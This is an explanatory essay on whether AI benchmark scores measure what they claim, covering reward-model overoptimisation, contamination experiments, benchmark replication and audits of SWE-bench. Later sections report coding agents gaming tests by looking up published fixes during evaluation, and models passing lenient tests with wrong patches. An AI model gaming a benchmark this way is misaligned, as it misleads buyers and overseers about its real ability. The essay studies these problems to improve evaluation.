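Researchers who study AI models can run experiments, whereas the inspectors who found altered ambulance times had to work backwards from old records. Researchers can train a model to raise one measure while recording a better one that is not used in training. They can also train two models on data that differ only in whether they include the test questions.

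### A score that rises while quality falls

Companies train chatbots partly with reward models. People choose between pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is meant to measure a construct, which here is what people want. Checking whether high-scoring answers are the ones people want takes many human judgements, which are expensive.

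In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by replacing people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. They then optimised answers for a high proxy score and recorded the gold score as they went.

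They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each:

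best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. A larger α means a bigger early gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper loss. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d depends only on n, the number of answers sampled.

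The first formula peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, values chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.25 standard deviations above the original model's when there are about 1,400 answers to choose from. Choosing from 60,000 answers takes about forty times as much computation and lowers the gain to 1.16.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. Its predictions held up when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the original data. They also found that larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing.

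The fall in the gold score rules out the mildest explanation, that the proxy's errors were normal and independent of quality. With such errors, the gold score would have lagged behind the proxy score but kept rising with it, as it did for the employer with 100 applicants. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect. As optimisation continued, the answers became less like those the proxy had learned from.

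The gold model is also only a reward model. It may make some of the same errors as the proxies, and the experiment could not detect those shared errors. People who label answers can also be fooled by an answer that merely looks right. For both reasons, the experiment may understate the problem.

Later work found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that over-optimisation persists in all the main training methods, and also when a system only selects among finished answers.

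Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true quality can be no more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the limit on divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and may do harm. More data raises it very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37 per cent.

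Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and proxies of up to 4 billion. The best gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that the score rises slowly.

A company that tunes a model to a benchmark is using the benchmark as its proxy, so these experiments test the third step from score to claim, whether a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The proxy scores were genuine throughout, but past the peak, higher scores came with worse answers. I expect a benchmark with checkable answers to be harder to exploit than a reward model, because a wrong sum is wrong however well the model presents it, but this helps only if the model has not already seen the answers.

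### Planting the test in the training data

Contamination concerns the first step, which is whether the seller obtained the score as stated. Outsiders rarely know what a company's training data contained, so several groups have contaminated models on purpose.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the score, but at around a hundred it jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none of them, like the models trained without the test.

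Adding randomness to the models' answers also removed much of the gain. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. Long solutions were harder to reproduce for the same reason.

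The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, and the clean ones could do essentially no competition maths. Models this weak had little ability to learn anything general from the leaked solutions, so bigger models might behave differently. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters gained more than 20 percentage points from training on reworded test questions. A company that removes only exact copies of test questions from its training data could therefore still get an inflated score.

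*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without leaked tests. The contaminated version was trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on three of the mathematics tests and the average over all six benchmarks.

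| Training data | AIME 2025 | Minerva | AMC 2023 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 21.7 | 34.0 | 77.5 | 42.5 |
| 10,000 clean examples plus the tests | 40.0 | 44.5 | 77.5 | 53.3 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 60.0 | 37.5 | 92.5 | 61.2 |

The leaked data raised scores by about 11 points, though it was only roughly 1 per cent the size of the largest clean set. But scores were still far from perfect, and on one test the leak made no difference. Training on far more clean data raised scores by about 19 points, so a large jump in a company's scores is not in itself a sign of contamination.

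Contamination also doesn't necessarily make a model worse at other tasks. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested two levels of contamination on ten models. The mild level mixed a benchmark into 20,000 ordinary examples to imitate carelessness, and the strong level trained the models three times on the benchmark alone to imitate cheating. The models memorised test questions but kept their general abilities.

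The effect of a leak depends on later training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted benchmark answers between 4 and 144 times and found that the effect grew with repetition but could fade as training continued. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh data diluted it. But *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that the effect can return. After the first stage of training, contaminated and clean models scored almost the same on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, so an audit at that point would have missed the effect. The later stages, which teach a model to answer questions, produced a gap between them. The gap did not widen in the same way on a different test of the same skill, so the contaminated models had not simply become better at maths.

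Prompting a model with part of a test can reveal that the test has leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes giving four public models a few items from each of 20 benchmarks and letting them continue the text. Some wrote out other items from the same test, with the answers. The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked item marked wrong.

This correction is deliberately harsh. Suppose a model gets 800 out of 1,000 questions right, including 50 leaked ones. Counting those 50 as wrong lowers its score to 75 per cent. But the model solved 750 of the other 950 questions, or 79 per cent, and would probably have solved a similar share of the leaked ones without the leak. The larger danger is that the prompts miss a leak, which leaves the score uncorrected.

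Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the standard software they used to mark the MATH test gave the official solutions only about 70 per cent. They worked with its developers to fix it, but earlier scores from that software may be too low.

### New questions, same test

An outsider who can't inspect the training data can write new questions of the same kind and check whether the model scores as well on them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports an early and careful attempt, in which researchers collected new images by following the original procedure for building ImageNet and tested existing models on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test images.

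One possible reason was that years of competition had fitted the models to the old images. In that case the order of the models should have changed, since some had benefited from more tuning than others. It hardly did. The paper's explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. In one version of the new test, limited to images that most annotators agreed on, the top 13 models lost at most one point and none moved by more than one place. (This version counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses, which accounts for part of the smaller drop.)

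In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet using only captions to select the images. Models trained on the original did much worse on the new version, which shows how much the choice of images matters. ImageNet's makers had looked at the pictures when selecting them, which favoured stereotypical examples. A photograph selected because its caption mentions a dog may show one that is small, half hidden or unusual-looking.

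In 2024 the company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Several families of models scored clearly lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops. Harder problems would have lowered every model's score, so these uneven drops are stronger evidence of contamination than the even drops on ImageNet.

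The leading models' result also gives reason not to assume that contamination explains most of a high score. But the result is for models from 2024, and a fresh copy of a test works only until its own questions leak.

### A poor gauge and a good contest

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt draws a more hopeful conclusion from such results. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including Goodhart's law, and asks why benchmarks worked anyway. Machine-learning researchers put test data on the internet, against statisticians' advice to keep it private. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a small set of images in ten classes. The order of models on CIFAR-10 still largely matches their order on ImageNet, although one would expect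 the leaders to be mostly lucky or overfitted after so many attempts. The ImageNet order, in turn, largely matches the order on many other datasets.

Hardt argues that benchmarks are good for ranking models but poor measures of how accurate each model is. A model that scores 85 per cent on one set of images may score differently on another, but a model that beats it on the first set tends to beat it on the second too.

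Most earlier evidence for this came from datasets that resembled ImageNet, often with the same classes or the same source of pictures. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, but the classes are different and no person checked the labels. They chose images from the web by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. A program trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97 per cent of the time.

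They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet of 2012 to much later ones. For the ImageNet ranking, they used versions of the same designs that others had already trained on ImageNet. Because they knew that ranking, they might have kept adjusting a disappointing model until it ranked where they expected. They guarded against this by fixing the rules and giving every design the same tuning budget.

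The nine designs ranked in the same order by accuracy on both datasets. Accuracy ranged from 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet and from about 40 to 60 per cent on ImageNot. Salaudeen and Hardt also compared the improvements by dividing each design's accuracy by AlexNet's, and the ratios on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. If researchers had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot instead, they would probably have picked the same winners.

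Mislabelled images do little harm to a ranking of models. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, and two models correctly recognise 90 and 85 per cent of the images. Their answers will match the labels about 72 and 68 per cent of the time. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still ranks higher. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a related theoretical result that, when annotators are unreliable, a benchmark ranks models best with one label for each image, rather than several labels for fewer images.

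This is strong evidence, and it suggests that a buyer may be safer relying on a seller's claim that "our model is more accurate than theirs" than on "our model is 90 per cent accurate", provided the seller did not choose the benchmark because its model won there. The main limit is that the nine designs differed a lot in accuracy. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on CIFAR-10, many of the best had overlapping margins of error. A benchmark that distinguishes AlexNet from its successors may not distinguish two rival models released in the same month.

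Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar view of ImageNet. About 20 per cent of its images have more than one plausible label, yet model rankings stay largely the same whether a model gets one guess or five.

### When the contestants prepare differently

In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same images. Companies now train language models on different data and usually keep that data secret. Hardt recognises that this threatens the argument and compares it to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

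Cramming need not involve leaked questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied what happens when developers include material that resembles a test, such as multiple-choice questions or worked maths problems. They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, using the equation

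A = a × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones trained with the same computing power. This difference was 7 points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

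They then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks. Both leads fell to half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the extra training had not simply made all the models equal.

Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, which used only older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave extra training to copies of some of them. The copies outscored the older models that had not received it by about as much as the newer models had. Further training for both groups removed this lead. In the second, the researchers took two benchmarks on which newer models had no lead and listed the answer options in the style of MMLU. The newer models then led, although the questions were the same. Memorised questions should have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become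 better at multiple choice.

Whether this makes the original scores misleading depends on the claim they are used to support. Someone who needs a model to solve school maths problems benefits if its developer trained it on hundreds of thousands of them, so the 19 points may be real for that buyer. But they are poor evidence that the newer models learn more from the same computing power, or that they would do better on tasks their developers had not prepared them for.

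Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested the ranking thesis on 61 language models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ for the models as released was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Even the two maths benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55 with each other.

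After each model received the same training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88 per cent of model pairs in the same order. The two maths tests reached 0.84. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Hardt's thesis therefore holds quite well when models have had the same training, but much less well for the models that people can download.

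Even the better figure probably overstates the agreement among models of similar ability. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will put a very large model above a very small one. Zhang and colleagues also had to leave out larger models because of the cost.

The method measures how good each model can become with further training, so it suits a buyer who plans to train a model on the firm's own data. Zhang and colleagues agree that ordinary testing remains useful for a buyer who will use the model as it comes. The method also requires permission to train the models, which many sellers do not give, and suitable training data for every test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for such data by training each model on the test questions without the answers. This brought the rankings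 on two maths benchmarks closer together.

Combining many benchmarks into one ranking also lets the addition of weaker models change which model leads. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's places on three tests. Model A comes first on the first two tests and second on the third, for a total of 4. Model B comes second on the first two and first on the third, for a total of 5, so A leads. Two weaker models then enter and finish behind both on the first two tests but between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt warns that the more varied the tests, the more sensitive a combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes like this. A buyer can avoid the problem by ignoring the combined ranking and comparing A and B on the test closest to the work they need done.

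## Audits of benchmarks: the case of SWE-bench

Even the test that most resembles a buyer's work may be a poor one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 522, and divided those among 29 expert reviewers. The reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

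Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. Most papers defined the ability in question, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". And 27.0 per cent took some of their questions from convenient sources, which can cause problems if a source was built for another purpose. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well a model handles larger ones.

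These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its makers never defended it. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately in their answers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Bean and colleagues do consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, and want more care only when people use its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

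One way to check whether a benchmark measures what it is named for is to see which other benchmarks rank models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. That could be because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, so it doesn't prove that the tests are bad. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, is more worrying. It ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, and it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

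A review of hundreds of benchmarks can't go deeply into any one of them. SWE-bench, a programming test, is worth examining more closely because companies have relied on it heavily and many people have audited it.

### From bug report to test

Programmers who share code on the website GitHub report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Someone then proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project. The change often comes with tests, short programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should.

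Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this history into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the changes that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that altered the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

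The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It then writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. The patch counts as correct if the tests that the original fix made pass now pass, and the tests that passed before still do. In 2023, the best-performing model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks.

SWE-bench was much closer to real work than earlier coding benchmarks, most of which asked for a few lines of code. But programmers had written each test to check one particular fix, sometimes after a long discussion. Such tests may require details missing from the issue, so that a correct patch fails and lowers the score. They may also check so little that a wrong patch passes, which raises the score.

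### Five hundred checked tasks

OpenAI suspected that strict tests and vague issue descriptions were making models look worse than they were. In one task, the tests required a warning in the exact words that programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each. OpenAI removed every task in which any of the three found a serious problem, 68.3 per cent of the total, and chose 500 from the remainder.

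GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 33.2 per cent on the new set, up from 16 per cent on the old one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose on tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible ones.

The developers rated each task on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests rejected valid solutions, both of which lower scores. The only place to mention tests that were too easy to pass was under "other major issues", so lenient tests were more likely to get through the screening.

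SWE-bench Verified soon became a standard number in launch announcements and sales presentations. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. The test was fairly narrow. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that an engineer who knew the code could probably finish about 90 per cent of the tasks in under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks came from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain thought a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model could fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects. Many companies would pay for that, but an engineer's work involves much more.

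### 59.4 per cent of 138

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. To find out whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tasks, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required specific details of how the fix was written, such as a function name that the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the task did not describe, and 5.1 per cent had other problems.

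So the engineers found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16 per cent of the 500. But people remembered the larger percentage more easily than the subset of tasks it described. A field guide by theorydelta, for example, gives the finding for SWE-bench Verified as "59.4% of test cases found flawed". If that were true of the whole benchmark, about 297 tasks would have flaws of this kind, and it would be hard to explain how models were passing 80 per cent of the 500.

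The 138 tasks were a poor sample of the benchmark because OpenAI had chosen them for being hard to pass. Tests that reject correct work make a task hard to pass, so they should be much more common among the 138 than among the other 362, which o3 solved consistently. The share of all 500 tasks with overly strict tests may therefore be close to 16 per cent. The audit is much less informative about lenient tests, because those would mostly be among the tasks that models passed.

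Brand and Denain had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at only 5 to 10 per cent. They reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI examined more tasks with more reviewers, which could explain some of the gap. The rest may reflect disagreement about what a good engineer should be able to infer from a short bug report and the surrounding code.

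OpenAI also looked for contamination, which affects the first of the four steps from score to claim. It used one model to prompt three others, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the published fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the issue did not name, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from a later version of Django.

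This example shows how the two problems can combine. A test with an unstated requirement is much less unfair to a model that has seen the fix than to one that has to work it out. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting Verified scores. Its conclusion goes further than its evidence. The questioning showed that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores, and in experiments with planted answers the benefit varied a great deal. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check the 59.4 per cent figure.

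### The recommended replacement

In the same announcement, OpenAI advised developers to report SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI had built this benchmark with harder tasks, several programming languages and written requirements for each issue. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months.

OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's summary figure of about 30 per cent refers to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4 per cent figure. In one task, the instructions specified one space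 at the start of a line but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The best model's score of 80.3 per cent is higher than these flaws would suggest. The engineers thought the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark was tests that checked too little, which would help a model. Roughly another quarter of the tasks had flaws that should mostly have made correct work fail, so a model that solved everything else would score about 75 per cent. A model can sometimes pass these flawed tasks by guessing an unstated requirement from the habits of a project, and it can also pass if it already has the answer.

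OpenAI had something to gain from dropping SWE-Bench Pro. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had used it in a ranking of coding agents, where OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. In June the firm replaced Pro with a benchmark called DeepSWE. Codex then rose from 65 to 76 points overall and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. OpenAI's stake in the result is a reason to want someone else to confirm its finding, and the benchmark's makers later did.

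The harness also affects scores on Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that in its tests GPT-5.4 solved 50.5 per cent of the tasks in a bare harness and 54.7 per cent in OpenAI's own. A four-point difference between two models could therefore come entirely from the software around them.

### Looking up the answer

SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that people have already fixed, so the answers are public. A model may reproduce them from its training data. An agent, a model that can use tools, may also look them up during the test.

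In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, used an AI auditor to read all 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 on its highest setting. In 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the agent had found the published fix rather than working one out. When Cursor reran the benchmark under stricter conditions meant to prevent this, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

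The 63 per cent, about 400 tasks, is also easy to misread. If the agent could not have solved any of these tasks without looking up the answers, its score would have fallen to about 32 per cent. It fell by only 14 points, or about 100 tasks, so the agent could apparently have solved about three quarters of the 400 without looking. The stricter conditions may also have cut it off from legitimate help, in which case looking up answers added less than 14 points to its score.

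Scale AI later found a similar pattern on the benchmark. One leading model had copied the published fix on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it still solved 237 of them when it could no longer look up the fix. Copying clearly inflated the model's score, but by far fewer than 351 tasks.

The models' scores were not inflated equally. Under the stricter conditions, the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on Pro, while Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7. Such uneven inflation can mislead a buyer who compares two models. Cursor has a commercial reason to discredit public benchmarks, since it promotes its own private benchmark, CursorBench. But it probably did not make up the findings to suit itself, because its own model had the largest drop in the study.

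The developer Poolside found the same behaviour during training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin report that the SWE-Bench Pro score of one of Poolside's models rose by 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent, which would have put it at the top of the public ranking. The team became suspicious because the model had not improved on other benchmarks, and found that it was looking up answers. A company that had not investigated could have published the score in good faith. Telling the model not to look up answers reduced the problem but did not end it.

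Engineers routinely look things up, and a good agent should too. Adams and colleagues found cases where they could not decide whether an agent was cheating or learning sensibly from earlier work. Nobody has yet published the fix for a new bug in a buyer's own code, so a score that depends on finding published fixes will not carry over to that work.

### Wrong patches that pass

Auditors can find overly strict tests by studying failed attempts, but to find lenient ones they have to study attempts that passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original programmers changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of the SWE-bench leaderboards, summarises research on three systems that found 7.8 per cent of their passing patches were wrong.

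In a later audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by creating deliberately wrong patches that passed the old tests and then adding tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8 per cent of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved the agent to fifth place.

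In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents examine each passing patch and write tests for anything in the task description that the patch seemed to have missed. They kept a test only if the original human fix passed it, and a second agent checked that the task required the behaviour being tested. Across five coding benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, they rejected 34.4 per cent of 4,487 passing attempts, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent.

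The audits covered different models and benchmarks, and the later ones were more thorough, so the rise from 8 to 34 per cent does not mean that models began writing worse patches. A stronger test can also be unfair. One task described in *SWE-ABS* involves passing a database password to another program. The old test tried only passwords stored as text, and 25 patches failed a new test that supplied other types of data, such as a number. The original fix handled those types, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, did not ask for this. Engineers might disagree about whether the 25 patches are wrong or the new test demands something unstated. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests tied too closely to the original fix, but no procedure can determine what a vague request requires.

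The corrected scores are also one-sided. Yao and colleagues rechecked only the attempts that had passed, so their 33.2 per cent does not account for any correct work that strict tests rejected. Rechecking only the failures would instead bias the score upward. Estimating the true success rate would require rechecking both passes and failures.

It is uncertain how much these flaws affect comparisons between models. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), drawing on an earlier audit, reports that lenient tests on Verified overstated performance by 2.3 per cent but changed 40.9 per cent of the leaderboard. When dozens of systems have nearly the same score, a small correction can reorder them.

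Researchers also disagree about whether tasks that give the answer away are flawed. *What's in a Benchmark?* describes a manual check of 251 patches from an early system, which found that the issue contained the complete solution in 32.67 per cent of cases. Brand and Denain do not count this as a flaw, because people who report real bugs often suggest how to fix them. They are right if the question is whether a model can handle ordinary bug reports, but such tasks are weak evidence that it can work out a fix alone.

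### What maintainers would accept

A patch that passes every test may still be useless to the project. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models. The patches covered 95 tasks in Verified, and all had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written the patches.

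Maintainers can be overly strict, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passed the tests on 60 per cent of tasks and maintainers would accept its work on 30 per cent, the adjusted acceptance rate would be 44 per cent, and the gap between passing and acceptance would fall from 30 points to 16.

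Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others for more serious faults, such as breaking other code or not solving the problem.

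METR's study bears more directly than the other audits on the fourth step, whether an ability carries over to use. But its conditions differed from ordinary work in ways that probably made the models look worse. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and a current model might do much better.

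In a smaller check, METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding of 82 flawed tasks. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent, and METR had not chosen them at random. OpenAI also asked whether a test could reject correct work, while METR asked whether it had wrongly rejected a particular patch, so METR's check would not count an unfair test if the patch was wrong anyway.

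### Repairing the benchmark

In October 2026 the AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI published a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that AI agents had flagged. When they changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve it from the new text alone. The engineers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 66 per cent. The table sorts these 480 tasks by their main flaw.

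| Main flaw | Tasks | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or setup | 247 | Lowers |
| Tests require something the instructions never mention | 141 | Lowers |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Raises |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 | Raises |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

By this count, flaws that could make correct work fail outnumbered flaws that made passing too easy by about seven to one, but this does not show that the old scores were mostly too low. Many of the grading repairs were precautions, such as running only the relevant tests, and may seldom have changed a result. One of the two final audits covered only failed attempts, so it could not have found a wrong patch that passed. The table also doesn't count agents looking up answers, which the new version prevents by restricting what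 they can access during the test.

Scale AI benefits if developers keep using its benchmark, so it had a reason to present the problems as repairable. But it admitted to more faulty tasks than OpenAI had alleged. A separate group reached a similar view of the original version of Pro in *SWEPatchTest* (2026). Its AI-based check of test quality passed 461 of the 731 tasks in Pro, compared with 110 of the 113 in DeepSWE.

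On the revised version, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the tasks, and the lowest-scoring of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2 per cent. So the audits did not show that the best models were bad at this kind of work. The tasks are still public, though, so a model may have memorised some of the fixes in training even when it cannot look them up during the test.

Sellers also respond to leaked tests by writing their own and keeping them secret. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI, which reported a score of 73.1 per cent on an internal benchmark when it launched GPT-5.5, but did not explain what the benchmark contained or how other companies' models scored. Secret questions are harder to leak, but outsiders cannot check whether the tests are fair or whether the seller chose tasks that suit its model. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those on private benchmarks, to come with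 a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed and what they did about leaks.

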